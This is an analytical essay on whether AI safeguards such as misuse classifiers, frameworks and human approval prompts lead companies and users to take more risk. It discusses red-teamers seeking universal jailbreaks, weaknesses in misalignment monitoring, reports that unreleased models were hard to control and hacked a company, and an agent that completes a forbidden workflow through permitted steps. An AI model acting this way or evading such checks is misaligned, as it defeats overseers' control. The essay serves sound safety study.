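The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. According to OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, the company could similarly deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold once it had added the required safeguards and confirmed that the model needed no others.

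Both OpenAI's original 2023 framework and its revised version let the company release a more dangerous model if it adds enough protection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The change was smaller than this suggests, because the original limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

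Suppose a framework caps the remaining harm at T. If a model would do harm H without safeguards, and safeguards remove a fraction e of it, the company may release the model when (1 − e) × H is no more than T. The most hazardous model it may release therefore has

H = T / (1 − e).

With no safeguards, H can be no larger than T. It can be ten times T when e is 0.9, and a hundred times T when e is 0.99. A company that always released the most capable model the rule allowed would offset all of the safety benefit of better safeguards, much as Wilde thought drivers do, though the company's limit is written and the drivers' is psychological. That isn't necessarily a bad policy, since more capable models are more useful and a company without a framework might accept more harm than T.

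The rule depends heavily on the estimate of e, especially when safeguards are strong. If a company believes e is 0.99 but it is really 0.95, the remaining harm is five times the cap. If the company believes e is 0.5 but it is really 0.46, the harm exceeds the cap by only 8%. Real frameworks are also much vaguer than this formula, because "sufficiently minimized" is a matter of judgement.

Companies can also change the limit. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, and that Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now includes a table of capability thresholds and protections that it recommends for the industry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters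 off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help, but says they don't meet the new threshold.

The new threshold may be a better measure of danger, but it also permits more hazard even though the safeguards have not improved. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how this kind of change went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. An internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

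### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or supply critical software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, the two are the same trained model with different safeguards.

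| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted security partners | Off | On |
| Fable 5 for biology (planned at launch) | A small number of researchers | On | Off |

The safeguards are mainly classifiers that screen for misuse. When one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such techniques completely. It hopes to make them so slow and costly that it can detect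 them before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

This is a clear case of a safeguard changing a release decision, because Anthropic had openly held back models of this class until the safeguards were ready. It held them back for safety reasons, which is the condition under which a safety layer can backfire.

Whether the release increased risk depends partly on harms that the classifiers don't cover. They are designed to detect people misusing the model, not an agent that misunderstands its task and deletes a database. For the model's own misbehaviour, Anthropic relied on tests in which Fable 5 rarely misbehaved, at a rate similar to that of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic says that Fable 5 can work unattended for longer than any earlier Claude model. If misbehaviour is equally likely in each hour of work, and people leave Fable 5 running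 for twice as many hours, this kind of harm doubles however well the classifiers work.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release the model sooner. Most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to use a safeguard whose accuracy is uncertain, because its mistakes mainly inconvenience users with harmless questions rather than endanger potential victims.

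The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a system card passage in which Anthropic said it would use a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. A hidden safeguard like this can make users trust the model's answers too much, because they would think they were getting its best work, though it can't make them overconfident about protection.

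### What kept the risk low

If a company releases a model behind safeguards and nothing terrible happens, the safeguards may have worked or the model may not have been dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on both explanations in assessing the risk that models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, it claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm.

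In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

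The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A company deciding about its next model needs to know why the current one has a good safety record. Suppose the current model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with safeguards in place. The chance without them might be 10%, if the safeguards remove 90% of the danger, or 2%, if they remove half. The company can't tell from the record alone which is true. If the next model would have a 20% chance without safeguards, and the safeguards remove the same share of the danger as before, the chance with them would be 2% in the first case and 10% in the second. A company that credits its safeguards for safety that came from the model's limited capabilities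 will therefore be overconfident just when capabilities grow.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from automated R&D had been low in July. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

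Anthropic kept releasing stronger models as its own estimate of the risk rose. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next versions, describes the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is only one release, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't hold risk at a fixed level.

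Anthropic has also overestimated a safeguard because it didn't know the safeguard was off. The Next Web reports that its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw harmful answers or an unusual lack of refusals. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low, which it later corrected to low.

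The lapse probably did little harm. A model searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing for dangerous answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind were now more likely. Testing the classifiers' accuracy could not have revealed the error in the February assessment, because the contractors' requests never reached the classifiers.

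Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI seem unconvinced by the safeguards. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that in internal tests, staff had found it difficult or impossible to control unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

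The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. It is still evidence that safeguards don't make everyone at an AI company feel safe. The people closest to the models may know the safeguards' weaknesses best. Several sources feared that executives would put profits first, which would be a conflict of interest rather than a false sense of security.

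One proposal was for companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. This would stop outsiders from misusing them, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A company could therefore be careful about releasing models and still take a great deal of risk in using them itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

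### Firms that buy models

There is much less evidence about the firms that buy these models. No published study appears to compare which model a firm chose, how long it tested or how much human review it used before and after it added guardrails. The survey answers from individual developers and the figures on companies that adopted Claude Code's auto mode come closest, but neither shows how a firm decides which model to buy or when to stop testing it.

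A firm can have a good reason to test less once it has a guardrail. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a system fails harmfully in fewer than one task in 1,000. Without a guardrail, it needs about 3,000 test tasks with no failures. If it trusts a guardrail to stop 90% of failures, the model alone can fail in one task in 100, and about 300 tests with no failures are enough to establish that. But if the guardrail stops only half of the failures, those 300 tests rule out only failure rates above one in 200 for the model and guardrail together, five times the firm's limit. The firm could avoid relying on the guardrail's advertised catch rate by running 3,000 tests on the combined system.

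Human review might decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that organisations push difficult decisions down to staff, who take the blame when a system fails. In its example, a nurse checking a medical chatbot doesn't notice that it has recommended a harmful medicine. A hospital could still require a nurse to check every recommendation, but use a new filter to justify giving each nurse twice as many. A survey that recorded only whether the hospital had human review would show no change.

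Comparing firms before and after they add guardrails could also mislead. Firms often add guardrails because they are about to give AI more important work, so they may switch to a more capable model at the same time for reasons unrelated to feeling protected. Fable 5 combines the two changes, since anyone who buys the stronger model also gets stronger classifiers. A better study would use a guardrail that a supplier introduced for different customers at different times, as seat-belt laws took effect in different states in different years. Researchers could then compare how long each firm tested, which model it chose and how long its staff spent on each review.

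### Who pays for a failure

Firms may also take less care because somebody else will pay for a failure. In its Customer Copyright Commitment of 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, and to pay any damages, if they had used the guardrails and filters in its products. The promise gives customers a reason to keep the filters on, but little reason to check for copied text that the filters miss. The arrangement could still reduce infringement overall, because Microsoft pays for those misses and can improve the filters for every customer at once. The promise doesn't cover other harms, such as bad advice, so it shouldn't make customers less careful about those unless they misunderstand it.

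Insurance raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that whether insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard depends on how careful firms were before they had insurance and on what insurers do to keep them careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but has an interest in its conclusions.

Insurance can work in either direction. For example, a safety review might cost $100,000 and reduce the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 2%. The review would prevent $300,000 of harm on average, so it would be worth doing.

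| Firm's position | What the firm itself gains from the review, on average | Does the firm pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, can pay the whole loss | $300,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, has only $2 million to lose | $60,000 | No |
| Insurer pays 80% of the loss, same premium for everyone | $60,000 | No |
| Insurer pays 80% and charges less after a review | Up to $300,000 | Yes |

Insurance makes a firm that could pay for all the harm it causes less careful if the insurer charges every firm the same premium. A firm with only $2 million to lose is already careless about a $10 million loss, because its victims or the public would bear most of it. Insurance would make that firm more careful if the law required it to insure the whole loss and the insurer charged less after a review.

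Insurers can also make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover those who break safety rules, and fund safety research. However, Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer that gives a discount for having a filter, without testing what the filter catches, would encourage firms to buy cheap filters and then rely on them.

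Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the product's buyers, because companies face little market penalty for these accidents and tend to underestimate them. For the most advanced AI, Trout recommends a legal requirement for catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, preferably one the AI companies own jointly. Such an insurer would have a strong reason to inspect its few customers closely. But it would have few past disasters to base premiums on, and could overrate safeguards for the same reasons the companies do.

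### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes how the crash happened.

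Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her and discarding its record of her movement each time, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

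Uber had weakened two other protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash. Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one in late 2017. The second operator had mainly recorded events on a laptop, and a new display made that job easy enough for one person. But a second operator could also have watched the road, and would have discouraged the first from watching television.

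Uber did little to prevent automation complacency in the remaining operator. It banned phones and had cameras inside the cars, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

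This is only partly a case of risk compensation. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking for technical reasons, and the NTSB did not find that it removed the second operator because another protection made it feel safe. But Uber did rely on the operator as a safeguard that allowed it to test immature software on public roads. It then made the operator's job lonelier and harder to supervise, and kept relying on that safeguard as if nothing had changed. A company with AI agents would do the equivalent if it justified a risky deployment by promising human review, then later cut the number of reviewers without reconsidering the deployment. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

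### Compared with what?

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the industry's reliance on guard models and filters shows it has failed to learn from past disasters, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. A component that is safe in one system may also be dangerous in another. Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A classifier that works well on chatbot conversations could likewise fail when a firm connects the chatbot's underlying model to its payment system.

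*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that safety frameworks provide security rather than safety. A system is secure if it stays within its owner's limits, but it is safe only if society is willing to tolerate the remaining risk, including risk from the way people use it. A gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but people are safe from it only if laws, training and habits also govern whoever has the key. By this standard, Fable 5 could be unsafe even if Anthropic's classifiers worked perfectly, and Anthropic would be the wrong party to decide how much risk is acceptable.

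That last point seems right, but the distinction is less sharp in practice. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and records how people use it, which controls the people as well as the model. Singhal also accepts that security measures can make the world safer. Singhal argues mainly about definitions and gives no evidence that companies with frameworks cause more harm than companies without them.

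Defenders of safeguards can reply that the real alternative is often a release without them. If that is certain to happen, any safeguard that catches something helps. If the alternative is no release at all, even an excellent safeguard leaves more risk than there would have been. Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that, without safeguards, an equally dangerous model would come out anyway, from the same company or a rival. A guarded release leaves 1 − e of the harm, so it reduces expected harm if it prevents the unguarded release and

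p > 1 − e.

If safeguards remove 90% of all harm, p only has to be above 10%. If they remove 90% of misuse, but misuse accounts for only half of the harm, e is 0.45 and p has to be above 55%. This calculation leaves out the model's benefits, which could justify a release that increases harm somewhat.

Based on Anthropic's own behaviour alone, p was fairly low in April 2026, because the company had chosen to hold the model back. Competitors could raise p, but releasing Fable 5 doesn't stop a competitor from releasing an unguarded model, and may encourage it to hurry. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others to justify a release that none would have made alone.

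## Trials of ways to keep people careful

An organisation that relies on a safety layer can try to keep people careful by getting them to pay more attention, correcting their beliefs about the layer, or giving them more to lose from a mistake. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but most of the trials were short and used older kinds of automation.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Main cost | How long researchers followed people |
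|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test items | Attention | Extra items to inspect | One session |
| Periods of manual control | Attention | Work the automation could have done | Three half-hour sessions |
| Practice with failures | Beliefs about what the aid misses | Training time | Training and a later test |
| Accountability | Incentives | Time spent checking | Simulated flights |
| Thinking before seeing the AI's answer | Attention | Less convenient decisions | About 15 minutes |
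| Driver monitoring | Incentives | Annoyance | A month |
| Prompts that explain consequences | Beliefs about the action | Twice the time per decision | About 20 minutes |

### Planted targets

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

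Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched screens of 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O, and four screens in five contained neither. The students found 68.0% of the targets. When the researchers added 50 screens with planted targets to every 150 ordinary ones, the students found 75.6% of the targets on the ordinary screens. They missed 24% fewer of these targets but had to inspect a third more screens.

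In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted screens became much better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. They didn't inspect more shapes when there were planted targets. A further experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

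A company could add fake dangerous commands to its developers' approval prompts. If it planted only file deletions, developers would probably get better at noticing deletions, which an action classifier may catch anyway. It would do better to plant failures its classifier can't detect, though it would have to know what those are. The fakes would also have to be convincing. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) notes that some of the fake threat images planted in airport baggage X-rays look artificial, which could undermine the method.

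Becker and colleagues measured the benefit while planted targets were still appearing, so it might disappear once the targets stop. Simpler measures have done worse. In experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, people kept missing rare targets even when they had to wait before responding or could see which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Adding a delay to an approval button may therefore achieve little.

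### Practice without the aid, and with a faulty one

Another way to restore attention is to give people the task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments, with automation watching the engines. They switched the engine task between the person and the automation, either according to a model or in response to the person's performance. Both methods made people better at noticing when the automation failed. A software company could similarly switch off its classifier for an hour, preferably in a sandbox, since developers might miss a dangerous command while it is off.

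People can also practise with an aid that fails. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that raised no alarm, while the others were only told that the system might fail. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later checked the alarms more and made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis.

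*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The plant experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic for omission errors, the main concern with safety layers, but its sample of 24 people is small. It also suggests that people learn about the particular failure they experience, much as the students got better only at finding the letter they had seen planted. A developer who watches a classifier allow a dangerous deletion may not become more careful about code that leaks data.

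### Holding people accountable

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. Wilkins cites the experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability improves performance, but adds that there is surprisingly little research on the subject.

Results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps the pilots already felt about as accountable as they could, while the students had little at stake until the researchers intervened. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that a company can make people check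 more by announcing a rule.

Accountability also has to be strong enough to make checking worthwhile. In the earlier example of a classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous commands, a developer has to read for about 41 hours to find each one that gets through. Developers who care only about the consequences for themselves would keep reading only if missing one carried a penalty worse than losing a working week. Small payments for accuracy restored some care in the "I don't know" experiments, where checking took seconds, but they would have little effect here. If a prompt doesn't show what a script will do, holding the developer responsible for approving it doesn't improve the check.

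### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, credit Buçinca and colleagues (2021) with showing that such designs reduce reliance on wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

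| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without reducing accuracy overall, but people found them more complex to use. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

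Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether forcing questions made people more careful with a language model's work. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who only identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, significantly less often than those who only answered the what-if questions but not significantly less often than those who had no questions. After the researchers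 adjusted for individual differences, people who identified assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those with no questions, the opposite of the unadjusted result, so the experiment is weak evidence that the questions helped. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though people who answered them overrelied on the AI most, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between such designs.

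### Alarms for inattentive drivers

Driver monitoring has been tested for longer, in the month-long study of people new to Tesla's Autopilot. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding windows of opportunity* that these drivers responded to the car's reminders faster as the weeks went by and had fewer lockouts, so the threat of a penalty did change their behaviour. But they also learned how long they could be inattentive before the alarms became unpleasant. Mueller and colleagues take the results as a sign that robust safeguards could shape safer driving. That is plausible, since the drivers learned exactly what the car required of them, although it required only a nudge of the wheel.

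Eye monitoring is harder to satisfy without paying attention, but drivers can still get around it. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics describes "check behaviors", in which a driver glances at the road just long enough to avoid an alert. Most drivers seem to tolerate the monitoring. Automotive Dive reports that only 4% of Subaru drivers in an IIHS study had switched off their car's attention monitor. Those who did so mainly found it annoying and thought it gave too many alerts.

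Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports on a survey of people whose cars have partial automation. Some of these systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, and others switch off. Drivers with the first kind were less willing to drive hands-free, by 40% to 48%. The survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

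For coding agents, penalizing developers for missing danger would work better than penalizing them for appearing inactive. A company could plant dangerous commands and withdraw automatic approval for a day from developers who approve one, a penalty they couldn't avoid by clicking faster.

### Fewer approvals with more in them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue, in which frequent prompts wear people out, as a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports the actions were automatically approved, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

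*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. In an invented example, the ten riskiest actions of the day include 70% of the dangerous ones, and the 100 riskiest include 95%. If a reviewer spots 60% of the dangerous actions they see when reviewing ten, but only 20% when reviewing 100, they catch 42% of all dangerous actions in the first case and 19% in the second. The conclusion depends on how quickly people tire and how well the system ranks risks.

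*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that asks for the user's approval before only some actions. It always asks before actions its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never asks before harmless ones, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may not be enough to make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each, while those who shared the decisions with a model saw ten prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, but were no more likely to refuse the unrequested actions. They may have taken longer because a larger share of their prompts were difficult cases.

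The information in an approval prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the tool are allowed, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

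Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of prompt, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
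| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fall from 55% to 24% is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the statement of consequences works better than the log. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the statement than with the log, but the plausible range runs from about 20 points lower to about 4 points higher.

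The fullest prompt takes about twice as long as the short description, so a company could use the fullest prompt for half as many actions without taking more of people's time. If the other half ran without approval, fewer unsafe actions would get through overall as long as that half contained less than about 41% of the unsafe actions. Dropping prompts at random would leave 50% in that half, so the company's selection would have to be only somewhat better than random.

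That estimate is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Dangerous requests are rare at work, which makes people more likely to miss them. The statement of consequences also comes from a monitoring program that detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. Users who trust the statement may overlook violations the program misses, so the prompt is itself a safety layer with limits. The Singapore report mentions Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks in which harmless-looking summaries mislead reviewers. Hossain and colleagues reduce that risk by building the statement from records of what the agent did rather than the agent's own account.

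### Hiding the layer

If people take more risks only in response to protections they notice, a company could keep users careful by not telling them that a safety layer exists. It wouldn't have to change users' incentives or keep reminding them to pay attention. None of the trials described here tested this with an AI system.

It would be hard to keep a safety layer secret from users, because they notice when it blocks something. Anthropic's plan for an undisclosed safeguard in Fable 5 lasted less than 48 hours after its announcement. The deployer would also know about the layer, and could respond by choosing a riskier model or testing less.

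Hiding a layer also stops people from directing their attention to what it misses. Suppose that a person catches 80% of errors alone, a layer catches 90% of the errors it covers, and 40% of errors lie outside its coverage:

| What the person knows | How the person responds | Errors missed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the layer | Still catches 80% of everything | 9% |
| Only that a layer exists | Catches 30% of everything | 32% |
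| What the layer covers | Catches 30% of covered errors and 90% of the rest | 8% |

In this example, a vague announcement does much worse than either secrecy or explaining what the filter covers. Explaining the coverage does slightly better than secrecy, but only if people shift their attention in response, which the experiments on failure training and planted targets suggest is difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can independently see what is happening. Someone who doesn't know about a filter may also misread its effects, for example by taking a missing warning from the model as a sign that there was nothing to warn about.

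The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also makes it harder to keep safety filters secret in some systems. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to give deployers instructions that explain the system's capabilities, limits and oversight measures. Providers must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand those limits and remain aware of automation bias. A provider that hid an important filter from the deployer or the overseer would probably break these rules. The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to describe every filter to ordinary users, and most coding agents probably don't count as high-risk.

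The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even once the duties apply, making overseers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much, since instructions have a poor record of doing so.

A company could instead tell people what the layer covers but hide its result for each action until they have made their own decision. They would know where the layer is weak and couldn't skip their own check because the layer had approved the action. They would spend as much time checking as they would without the layer, so this makes sense only for the few actions that could do serious harm.
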